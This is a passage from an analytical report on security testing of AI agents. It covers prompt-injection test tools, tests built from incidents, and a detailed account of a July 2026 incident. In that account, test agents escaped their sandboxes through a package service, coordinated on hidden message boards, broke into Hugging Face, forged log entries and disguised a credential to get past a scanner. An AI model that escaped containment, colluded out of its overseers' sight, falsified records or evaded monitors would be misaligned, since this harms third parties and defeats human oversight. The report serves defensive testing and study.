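The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Two of those gaps were only one or two cases and could easily be chance, and even the third, a gap of eight, isn't conclusive with 40 cases. As Zorz notes, the researchers also picked cases that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates apply to known weak spots. The experiment does show that an attacker's success rate doesn't guarantee a better defence.

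He and colleagues think the attack tools got stuck reusing the same tricks, because a tool earns as much reward for repeating a trick that works as for finding a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, they found that adding more attacks from either tool's collection soon stopped helping to explain kinds of attack that were new to the tools. They used a model to sort and grade the attacks, so this result is approximate.

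Their own system gives the attack tool an extra reward for each new technique. Agents trained on its attacks almost never followed standard planted instructions. An attacker allowed about 250 attempts at rewriting the text succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 cases. The retrained Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so the protection hadn't made it overcautious.

Duplicates are hard to count correctly in competitions too. Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text. Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, so the total of 8,648 still includes reworded versions of the same attack. *AutoPI* measures variety separately, using "coverage", the share of known attack techniques that succeeded at least once. An attacker who breaks 50 scenarios with one technique has a high attack success rate but low coverage.

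For a deployer, the number of separate repairs needed is often more useful than either figure. If a tester sends the kettle company 300 successful messages that all rely on the refund service accepting old approval numbers, the company has one flaw to fix, whereas ten messages that succeed for ten different reasons would give it ten flaws to fix.

### Old attacks, mock tools and suspicious models

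A published test loses value as developers train their models on it. Gray Swan therefore keeps the items in its tracker private and runs the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena repeatedly with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. New scenarios keep the test relevant but make rounds harder to compare. If attack success falls from 3% to 1%, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder. A tester can separate these effects by keeping a few older models in each round.

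Old tests can also contain mistakes. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, and some of the faults were in the attack scenarios. A broken scenario can make an agent look safe if the attack could never have worked, or unsafe if the check reads the wrong record.

Even a well-made mock tool differs from the real one. In the newer scenarios, some tools return prepared answers and others return answers generated by a language model. Neither kind reproduces a slow database, an expired login or a colleague who changes an order halfway through. A mock refund service that correctly rejects old approval numbers would hide the flaw in the kettle company's real service, which accepts them. The tester should send the same valid and invalid requests to both and compare the results. The mock workplace must also be isolated from outside systems, since a faulty sandbox can expose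 them, as happened in July 2026.

Mock tasks tend to be simpler than real work. In AgentDojo's basic design, any instruction in outside content is an attack, so an agent can do well by ignoring all of them. That wouldn't work in an office, where a customer's message may legitimately say where to send a replacement kettle. He and colleagues used a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, for their 560 practice tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as having longer tasks, plans that have to change along the way, and helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions would fail.

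Models may also suspect they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls evaluation awareness.

Some public contests now use real software. Reflection's report describes a three-week bug bounty, also run by Gray Swan, in which participants attack the harnesses that developers use in their products. This removes some of the differences between mock and real harnesses. But participants don't attack a particular customer's mailbox, database or refund service, so the kettle company would have to test those itself.

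## Tests built from incidents, and the July 2026 sandbox breach

A mock workplace contains only the dangers its designers thought of, and real failures reveal others. An incident-derived test is a repeatable test that recreates the conditions of a real failure, so a company can check whether a later version of its agent would fail the same way.

### From incident to test

Suppose the kettle company's assistant attaches an old approval number to a new refund, and the refund service pays the wrong person. Before repairing anything, the company needs to save the text the model received before each action, the assistant's stored notes, the refund service's logs, and the versions of the model, harness and instructions in use at the time. Deleting a misleading note may protect the next customer, but it also destroys evidence unless somebody has copied the note first.

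The tester then looks for the condition that failed and states it specifically enough to test, such as "the refund service accepted an approval that belonged to another refund" rather than "the assistant made a mistake." Public accounts of what failed aren't always reliable. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of those two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

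Next, the tester rebuilds the situation with imitation accounts and no connection to real systems. Wang and colleagues build every incident twice. One copy contains the hazard, meaning the part of the environment that the report blames. The other copy, the matched control, is the same except that the hazard is gone. They run a model repeatedly in both copies and estimate

τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

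where h is the harm, do(H) means that the tester has put the hazard in place, and do(¬H) means that the tester has removed it. Suppose the wrong person gets money in 12 of 30 runs when the rebuilt refund service accepts old approval numbers, and in none of 30 when it checks them. The estimated effect of the hazard is then 40 percentage points. Without the control, the tester might blame the service for a failure that came from a confusing task.

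The company also has to decide what counts as a pass. The refund service should reject an old approval number every time and still process genuine refunds. For the model's behaviour, the company needs to limit how many runs may fail and do enough runs for the result to be meaningful.

Finally, the company runs the test again whenever it changes the model, the harness, the instructions, the tools or the permissions. People call this "replaying" an incident, but they use the word for several different procedures.

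| What the tester does | What comes from the record | What runs afresh | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the whole run | Everything, including the model's outputs | Nothing new | That the record is complete enough to reproduce the run |
| Replays the run with a repair | Most outputs and tool results | The repaired code | Whether the repair would have stopped that run |
| Gives the recorded run to a reviewer | Everything the agent did | A monitor or reviewing model | Whether the reviewer would have objected |
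| Starts a new run in a rebuilt environment | The starting conditions | The model and everything around it | How often the failure still happens |

A failure may disappear by chance when an agent is rerun, so the tool in *Chronicle* (2026) replays the recorded run and executes new code only at chosen points. On six recorded failures, it reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a model. Its tests also caught every unrepaired failure and passed the repaired versions. Such tests are cheap to run and repeat the recorded behavior exactly, but they can't show what a newer model would decide in the same situation.

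### What incident records supply

A company with no incidents of its own can build tests from incidents elsewhere. The AI Incident Database collects public reports and groups them by event. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and includes case studies that show how attackers combined them. Testers can draw ideas from both. To recreate an incident, they also need to know which tools the agent had, what its account could do, who approved the action and which safeguard failed.

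Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found in *The Agent Incident Registry* that general incident databases did not consistently require such details. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for how autonomous a system was and what caused the failure. ATLAS is organised by technique rather than by event. Kumar and colleagues built a registry that requires these details, marking them as unknown where the source didn't establish them. They searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026.

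Their registry separates actual harm from harm that somebody demonstrated was possible. EchoLeak, for example, counts as demonstrated because nobody documented a customer losing data. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 81 involved actual harm.

The 24% doesn't measure the chance that an agent will cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. It also depends heavily on who publishes. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm, and leaving that site out raises the share to 31%.

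The registry is more useful for finding gaps in a test suite. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, an older benchmark of 1,054 planted-instruction cases. All of the benchmark's cases need an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve kinds of entry point. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Such failures may be overrepresented, since a deleted database is easier to notice than stolen data. But testing only for planted instructions would leave out a kind of failure that happens in practice.

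Company reports usually contain the most detail about causes. They can give exact times, the settings in use and what staff knew, which outsiders can't reconstruct from news stories. But the company chooses what to publish about its own failure, so a tester should compare its account with those of the victim and any outside investigator.

### Published suites

Few published test suites start from real agent incidents. Wang and colleagues compare theirs, called ROGUE-AI, with three smaller ones.

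| Suite | Incidents | What runs again | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensee | 1 | A model makes the decision again | No |
| *Chronicle* | 6 | Changed code, with recorded or simulated model outputs | No |
| Squidbrake | 12 | The reported commands, checked against a set of rules | No |
| ROGUE-AI | 96 | A current model makes the decision again | Yes |

ROGUE-AI, a test suite that appeared in November 2026, contains 108 rebuilds of 96 reported incidents. AI agents searched for the reports, wrote the rebuilds and reviewed them, at a cost of $3.28 per rebuild. Ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred. Agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

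One rebuild is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuild, running the software's tests wipes the live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs, while the records survived in all 15 control runs. In the rebuild of the Australian government portal incident, agents used a saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs.

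In 62 of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test, there was no attacker. The agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing to block. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut the harm rate to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%. However, someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and a company that already knows its tests can wipe the live database would do better to separate the tests from the database.

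Some of ROGUE-AI's figures look stronger than they are. Wang and colleagues accept a control only if even a deliberately reckless agent can't cause the harm in it, so the 1% figure is low largely by design. They report that 89% of the rebuilds reproduced the harm, but by their definitions one harmful run is enough to keep a rebuild from counting as "not reproduced". When a rebuild fails, AI agents diagnose the problem, change the rebuild and run it again, which could push the result towards the reported harm. Reassuringly, when they had some incidents rebuilt blind, harm occurred in 11 of 30 runs, close to the 11 of 33 in the original rebuilds.

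OpenAI also builds tests from its own incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around its sandbox to post results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only to the company's chat system. OpenAI paused access, wrote "incident-derived evaluations", and added a monitor that follows the whole task. It then ran the model again in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

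The company gives no counts for these tests. It notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same bad action, because of chance and imperfections in the rebuilt environments. It also reports, again without figures, that better results on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. Nobody seems to have published data showing whether agents that pass such tests later have fewer incidents.

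The practice is therefore still immature. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the tools for testing agents as immature too, and lists reliable replay among the missing capabilities. *AgentCheck* (2026) provides part of this by letting developers cause the same tool fault in their own agent before and after a repair. For now, a company can rerun ROGUE-AI on a new model for between $0.54 and $47, but it has to recreate its own incidents largely by hand.

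### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

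The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that stores software components and provides them on request. OpenAI ran this service on its own research network.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to reach missing files through the package service, then began leaving notes there for other agents | OpenAI reports no response |
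| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around this time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package service and scanned the network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found the administrator access, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service |
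| July 7–8 | Reached the internet by a new route and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
| July 10–13 | Used exposed credentials and unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research machines | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests, linked the two incidents and disclosed its part |

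METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, sent three investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

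Impossible tasks were a major factor. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Most agents rarely gave up, though some read the messages and declined to take part.

METR found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The first accounts of their motive were incomplete, including OpenAI's (2026) explanation on July 21 that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. The agents had found a way within hours to work out the hidden text for any task, but they believed that a second check would disqualify them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A reconstruction of the incident that only places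 an answer key outside the sandbox would leave out the agents' main reason for continuing.

### The boundaries that failed

The package service accepted requests from sandboxes that OpenAI meant to isolate, and it could fetch material from the internet. It also let agents in different sandboxes see traces of one another's activity and leave messages. The agents created the first message board without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them credentials that allowed them to write to the service.

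Many workloads shared the same credential. On June 26, agents used it and a previously unknown flaw in the service to gain administrator access. Separate credentials with fewer rights might not have prevented that, but they would have made it easier to identify the responsible run and cut off only that one.

When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and the agent went through the package service instead. A test that checked only for a direct connection from the sandbox would have passed.

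Responders handled the alerts separately. The team that noticed the message board and the internet access in late May apparently didn't get this information to the leaders who handled the July outage. The June responders had traced an alert to agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. When the service failed a week later, OpenAI treated it mainly as a break-in to repair, and its leaders didn't yet understand that agents from separate runs were working together.

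This delay may also have affected the model. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the research model's training to June 11. By then, the message board and the route to the internet were already in use. OpenAI found that the agents probed their surroundings more as training went on, and that the training sometimes rewarded this. If OpenAI had acted in May, it might have prevented some of that learning as well as the later break-in.

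Hugging Face's boundaries failed too. Its servers processed datasets that any user could upload, and a malicious dataset could make the servers run an attacker's commands. The servers also held credentials that gave access to other parts of the company's systems.

### Who detected it

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model helped sort the company's security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible.

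Investigators of the July 2026 breach had to read a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried refused to analyse it because it contained many real attack commands, so they used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. A company that plans to build tests from its incidents may need such a model ready in advance.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about the package service's accounts led OpenAI to the agents that were attacking its own network. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which is how the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

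OpenAI wrote in its July 21 disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the attack on its own network. But Hugging Face had already ended the agents' access to its systems on July 13, six days before the alert. Neither company could have reconstructed the incident from its own records alone. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that Hugging Face published the victim's view and OpenAI then supplied the part that Hugging Face couldn't see.

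### What OpenAI tested afterwards

OpenAI then built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that customers' versions use, compared with the lighter, generic prompts OpenAI uses to test research models.

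The result adds to the evidence that a model can behave very differently in a different harness. It is hard to interpret beyond that, because OpenAI hasn't published the original rate, the number of runs or the name of the model. The model probably wasn't the one that drove the attack, since OpenAI stopped all use of that model on July 25. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so either could account for most of the effect. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as belonging to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

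A hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures. If half of all runs compromised something with the lighter prompts, one in 200 would do so with the production settings, or about 100 runs in a test with 20,000 agents. In July, one agent's discovery on the message board was enough to help hundreds of others.

The comparison supports the narrower claim that OpenAI's customers were less likely than its researchers to see this behaviour. It doesn't show that the July sandbox was safe, because the sandbox lacked those safeguards. It also doesn't solve the problem for the next hacking test, because OpenAI leaves such safeguards out to measure what a model can do, and a prompt that makes the model more cautious might also hide some of its ability. A monitor outside the model avoids this drawback because it can allow attacks on the assigned target and block everything else.

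OpenAI also tested a reviewer of that kind, Codex's "auto-review", on a set of recorded runs from the incident. Auto-review uses a second model to check tool calls that need extra permissions, and it can block a call or ask the user. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

The agents weren't running during this replay, so it can't show whether they would have stopped after a refusal or looked for an action that the reviewer would allow. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July did something like the latter when it disguised a credential after a scanner had blocked it. OpenAI also doesn't report how often auto-review would have flagged legitimate work in the same runs. Codex's automatic checker missed most of the out-of-scope actions that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested, though an attack on another company should be easier to recognise.

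Third, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so a good result on the same incident is less surprising. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff who received one on June 27 let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but replaying old records can't test that rule.

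### A warning shot or an isolation failure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI argues that capable agents can now work around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person ordered. It also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

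Others think the sandbox was badly designed. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the incident raised many questions about who had designed OpenAI's sandbox and how it worked. He said the agents' access to a caching proxy (the package service) was unnecessary. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was warned after earlier tests that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

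OpenAI's own account gives this view good support. Models whose job was to find flaws in software had access to a package service that could reach the internet. Many runs shared a credential, and staff let a test continue after an alert. Security engineers knew about all of these problems long before AI agents existed. OpenAI has since removed the package service from these sandboxes, which suggests it could have managed without the service earlier, although it says its new controls slow research down.

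But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them tried or why agents that had described the attack as outside their task joined it anyway. METR found that when the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws within days, so a sandbox that would have held earlier models might not have held these. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

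The two readings are compatible, and each suggests its own test. A tester can test the isolation without a model, by checking from inside the sandbox whether any permitted service can be used to reach outside it. To test the agents, the tester has to give them a task they can't complete and see whether they stop and report that. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report in such cases.

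Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the hundredfold result. METR's investigation is the best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they did not examine whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its repairs were adequate, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR wrote that nothing important had been removed without disclosure.

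Many transcripts ran to millions of words, so the investigators couldn't read everything themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing agents' behaviour too charitably. They noticed no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

### What old incidents can't test

Companies can build tests only from incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. OpenAI published its observations from May because a later break-in led to an investigation. Without the break-in, other companies might never have learned that agents had begun leaving one another messages. Kumar and colleagues also set aside 52 leads because they couldn't find a source to support them. A database of incidents is therefore a poor guide to how common each failure is, and an empty category may only mean that nobody looked for that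 kind of failure.

The surviving records may also be incomplete or false. Most of METR's transcripts seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity, often because a sandbox had restarted. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, so the record showed a different command from the one that had run. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a careful forgery would be harder to detect. Many agents also stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR couldn't find out why. Outsiders can't rerun the incident with the same model either, because access to it is restricted as a sensible precaution.

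Even a perfect re-creation of an incident tests only one version of the failure, as OpenAI's repair in early July shows. After responders rebuilt the package service, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so a retest at that point would have been encouraging. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through the same service by another route, and they soon had a new message board. The repair had removed one flaw and the shared credential, but the sandboxes still had access to a service that could reach the internet.

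The kettle company could make the same mistake with its Friday refund. If it changes the refund service to reject approval numbers from earlier days, the old test case will pass. But the assistant could still attach a number the supervisor issued an hour earlier for another customer, and the service would pay the refund.

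## Who is in a position to test the whole system

A tester has to run the model, the harness, the refund service and the supervisor's screen together to find out whether the assistant would attach another customer's approval number to a refund. Suppose different organisations supply the parts of the system. A developer trained the model and runs it on its own servers, and a second company makes the assistant, including its harness and approval screen. The delivery firm supplies the parcel-tracking tool. The kettle company, as the deployer, provides the accounts, the data, the refund service and the staff.

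| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, every version of the model, and attacks on many customers | The model, and the filters on its own service |
| Maker of the agent product | The harness and, if it hosts the product, a log of each run | The harness, the default settings, the approval screen and often the choice of model |
| Tool supplier | The tool's code and the requests that reach it | What the tool does, how its description reads and which requests it accepts |
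| Deployer | Its own data, permissions, business rules and staff | The permissions, the approval rules, the choice of tools and whether to use the agent at all |

### The model developer

Only the developer can retrain the model, and it knows before anyone else when the model is about to change. It can also use what it learns from attacks on one customer to protect the others. Anthropic trains its models to recognise planted instructions, monitors live traffic to block attacks, and has outside red teams attack its systems. The kettle company couldn't do any of this. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the model provider accountable for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.

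Testing makes the developer's product safer, but a bad result can delay a release or help a competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that companies test their own agent systems with their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

The bigger problem is that the developer can't see the rest of the system. Anthropic itself points out that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. A developer could test its model on a hundred simulated refund services without including one that accepts old approval numbers.

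### The maker of the agent product

The product's maker can test the model and the harness together, and one repair can reach every customer. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer that needs its own governance. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack of finished products such as Copilot, including the model's lifecycle, the plugins and the safety systems. It could therefore fix EchoLeak without its customers' help.

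Microsoft accepts less responsibility for products that customers use to build their own agents. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. According to Liberty's summary in *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*, the documentation for Microsoft's agent-building kit makes application developers ultimately responsible for secure data flows. A buyer therefore needs to know which kind of product it has before assuming that the maker has tested it.

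Good test results can help the maker sell to careful buyers. But the usual fixes, such as stricter defaults and more approval prompts, can make the assistant look less capable in a demonstration. The maker also doesn't know what access each customer will give the assistant, or whether the customer's supervisor reads the approval prompts.

Buyers don't always ask for evidence of an attack test. CoSAI lists the minimum evidence customers should require from each kind of vendor. The list includes red-team results for a model provider and a penetration test summary for a cloud provider. For a provider of agent software, it includes documents about the agent's behaviour and override controls, and an auditor's report on the company's general security controls, but not red-team results or a penetration test summary. A vendor that sells a complete AI application should supply whatever applies from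 all three lists.

### The tool supplier

The delivery firm can inspect its server's code, and it knows when the tool changes. It can also reject bad requests, whatever caused the model to send them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking an outside service for threat models (analyses of how someone might attack it) and past security audits before connecting an agent to it.

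But the delivery firm sees only the parcel number the assistant sends. It doesn't know what the clerk asked for or which other tools the assistant has. It also has little to gain from testing one retailer's assistant, since the retailer pays for a wrong refund. The firm can reasonably be responsible for testing its own tool, but not everything a customer connects to it.

None of the eight roles in CoSAI's framework is a tool supplier; the closest is the data provider. The framework makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, although that developer may not be able to inspect how the tools work. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AgenFleet, a small agent vendor, leaves clients to vet outside tools because the company "cannot audit every tool your agents use".

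### The deployer

OpenAI argues that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. In one of its examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company's rules permit the vendor and the amount, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract, and only the company could have known that the payment was wrong for that reason.

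The deployer also bears much of the loss. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. And the deployer can act on a finding without waiting for a vendor, by removing a permission or switching the agent off.

The main objection is that the deployer may lack the access or the skill to run the test. OpenAI writes that customers may be unable to see some of the infrastructure, and that security teams should find out what evidence the provider can supply. If the maker hosts the assistant, the kettle company may never see the full text the model received. OpenAI also sells models and agents, so it benefits when customers accept responsibility for the results. This is a reason to ask what OpenAI offers in return, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

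Deployers have their own incentive to avoid thorough testing, since a serious finding can delay the savings that justified buying the agent. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* points out that refusing to use agents is also risky, because employees may adopt unapproved ones that nobody monitors. The guide advises heads of security to set limits on the risk and decide deliberately what to accept. The kettle company can't do that without knowing how much damage its assistant could cause.

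### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella made a broader case for deployer control in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 10, 2026). Engineers can't trace a model's output to particular training data or settings inside the model the way they can trace conventional software's behaviour to specific code. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella concludes that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what the model does on its behalf.

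Nadella would treat a model the way companies treat a powerful employee, who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies already give such employees an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. For a model, the equivalent controls have to sit outside it, which Nadella describes as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Models can check one another, but a company that relied only on those checks would have one opaque system monitoring another.

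Nadella also wants companies to test the entire system continuously, including how it handles attacks, failures and changes. Under this approach, a company should assume that the model is compromised, so testing only the model would make little sense. The kettle company would test what a compromised model could do with the assistant's account. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella also wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

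Neely (2026) compares AI models to employees in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. Even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the company's treasury account, because companies judge an employee's ability separately from deciding how much the employee may sign for. Neely argues that most AI deployments make both decisions with a single click.

The comparison with employees has limits, because a model update can change every copy of an agent at once, whereas a company can usually replace one unreliable employee without affecting the others. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that models deployed in government agencies can pose a risk indistinguishable in practice from that of human staff, but that insider-risk policies and detection programmes have not yet adapted.

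A deployer also can't do everything Nadella asks, because only the developer can provide the visible model reasoning he calls non-negotiable. Microsoft has a commercial interest as well. Nine days after the essay, it announced controls for what it calls the "agentic insider" (Riley, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, 2026). A small company that accepts the argument might buy those controls from Microsoft, and would then depend on a vendor's assurances again.

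### Shared responsibility, from the cloud to agents

Cloud computing raised a similar question when companies began renting computers that someone else ran. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the answer, in which the provider secures the cloud itself, including the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers, and the customer secures what it puts there, such as its data, accounts and settings.

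The division depends on the service. If the kettle company rents a bare server, it has to update the operating system and every program on it. If it rents a platform for running its own programs, the provider maintains the operating system. If it buys a finished email service, the provider also maintains the email program, but the company still decides who has an account.

CoSAI adapted this model for AI in May 2026. It divides a system into five layers: the business use, the information, the application, the platform and the model. Each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI's example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness, the platform provider for keeping the damage from spreading, the application developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying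 the data and planning a response. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) warns that without such a division, each party blames another.

Accountability also depends on how independently the agent works. When a person approves each plan, CoSAI holds the application developer mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour. When people handle only exceptions, the provider of the agent platform shares that accountability. If the kettle company changed one setting so that refunds under £20 no longer needed approval, it could change who is accountable for those refunds without the vendors knowing.

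CoSAI's framework helps sort out responsibility after a failure, but is less clear about who should look for failures beforehand. It lists adversarial testing separately for the model, the platform and the application. The other entries in the platform and application lists name a responsible party, but the entries for adversarial testing don't. CoSAI tells organisations that deploy fully autonomous agents to run red-team exercises at least every three months, but that advice doesn't cover the kettle company's assistant, which needs approval for refunds.

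A second published responsibility model, Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), addresses agents more directly. It builds on an earlier framework that divides 247 control objectives among five kinds of organisation but doesn't fully cover agents that delegate work, keep memories or use other companies' tools. Agent 3SRM adds an "Agent Owner", who bears ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and can't pass it on. But naming the kettle company as owner doesn't give it access to the AI model's input or permission to attack a vendor's servers.

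### When the system changes after the test

Suppose the kettle company tests its assistant in March and sees no wrong refunds in 300 runs. In April, the developer replaces the model. The March results may not hold for the new model, which the developer has tested, but not with the company's refund service. The company may not know that the model has changed.

Anthropic acknowledges that one model generation can substantially change what agents can do. CoSAI gives healthcare as an example of a field where organisations can't determine who validates such changes unless that responsibility is clearly assigned. OpenAI's checklist for heads of security recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new environment to run in, but doesn't mention a new model. To close this gap, the developer has to announce a model change and keep the old version available for a while,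 and the deployer has to repeat its tests before switching.

Tools can also change after a test, for example if the delivery firm adds a function for redirecting parcels. OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed them. This also takes cooperation, because the delivery firm knows about the change first, the harness can block the new function, and only the kettle company can say whether its assistant should ever redirect a parcel.

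Failures are hardest to assign when they arise only from combining products that are each safe alone. For example, the kettle company might also buy a bookkeeping agent from another vendor. Each night, this agent reads the customer records and pays any credit it finds. The customer service assistant can edit those records but can't pay anyone without the supervisor's approval. The bookkeeping agent can pay but never reads mail from outside. Each vendor tests its own product and finds nothing wrong. But the assistant could record a false claim from a customer's email as a credit, and the bookkeeping agent would then pay it without the supervisor ever seeing it.

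OpenAI writes that "composition tests should be first-class security tests", but the number of combinations grows quickly. With n tools or agents, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

so ten products make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, without counting failures that need three products. No vendor knows which other products a customer has installed. The deployer does know, and it can start with the combinations that connect text from strangers to money or private data.

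### Dividing the work inside a company

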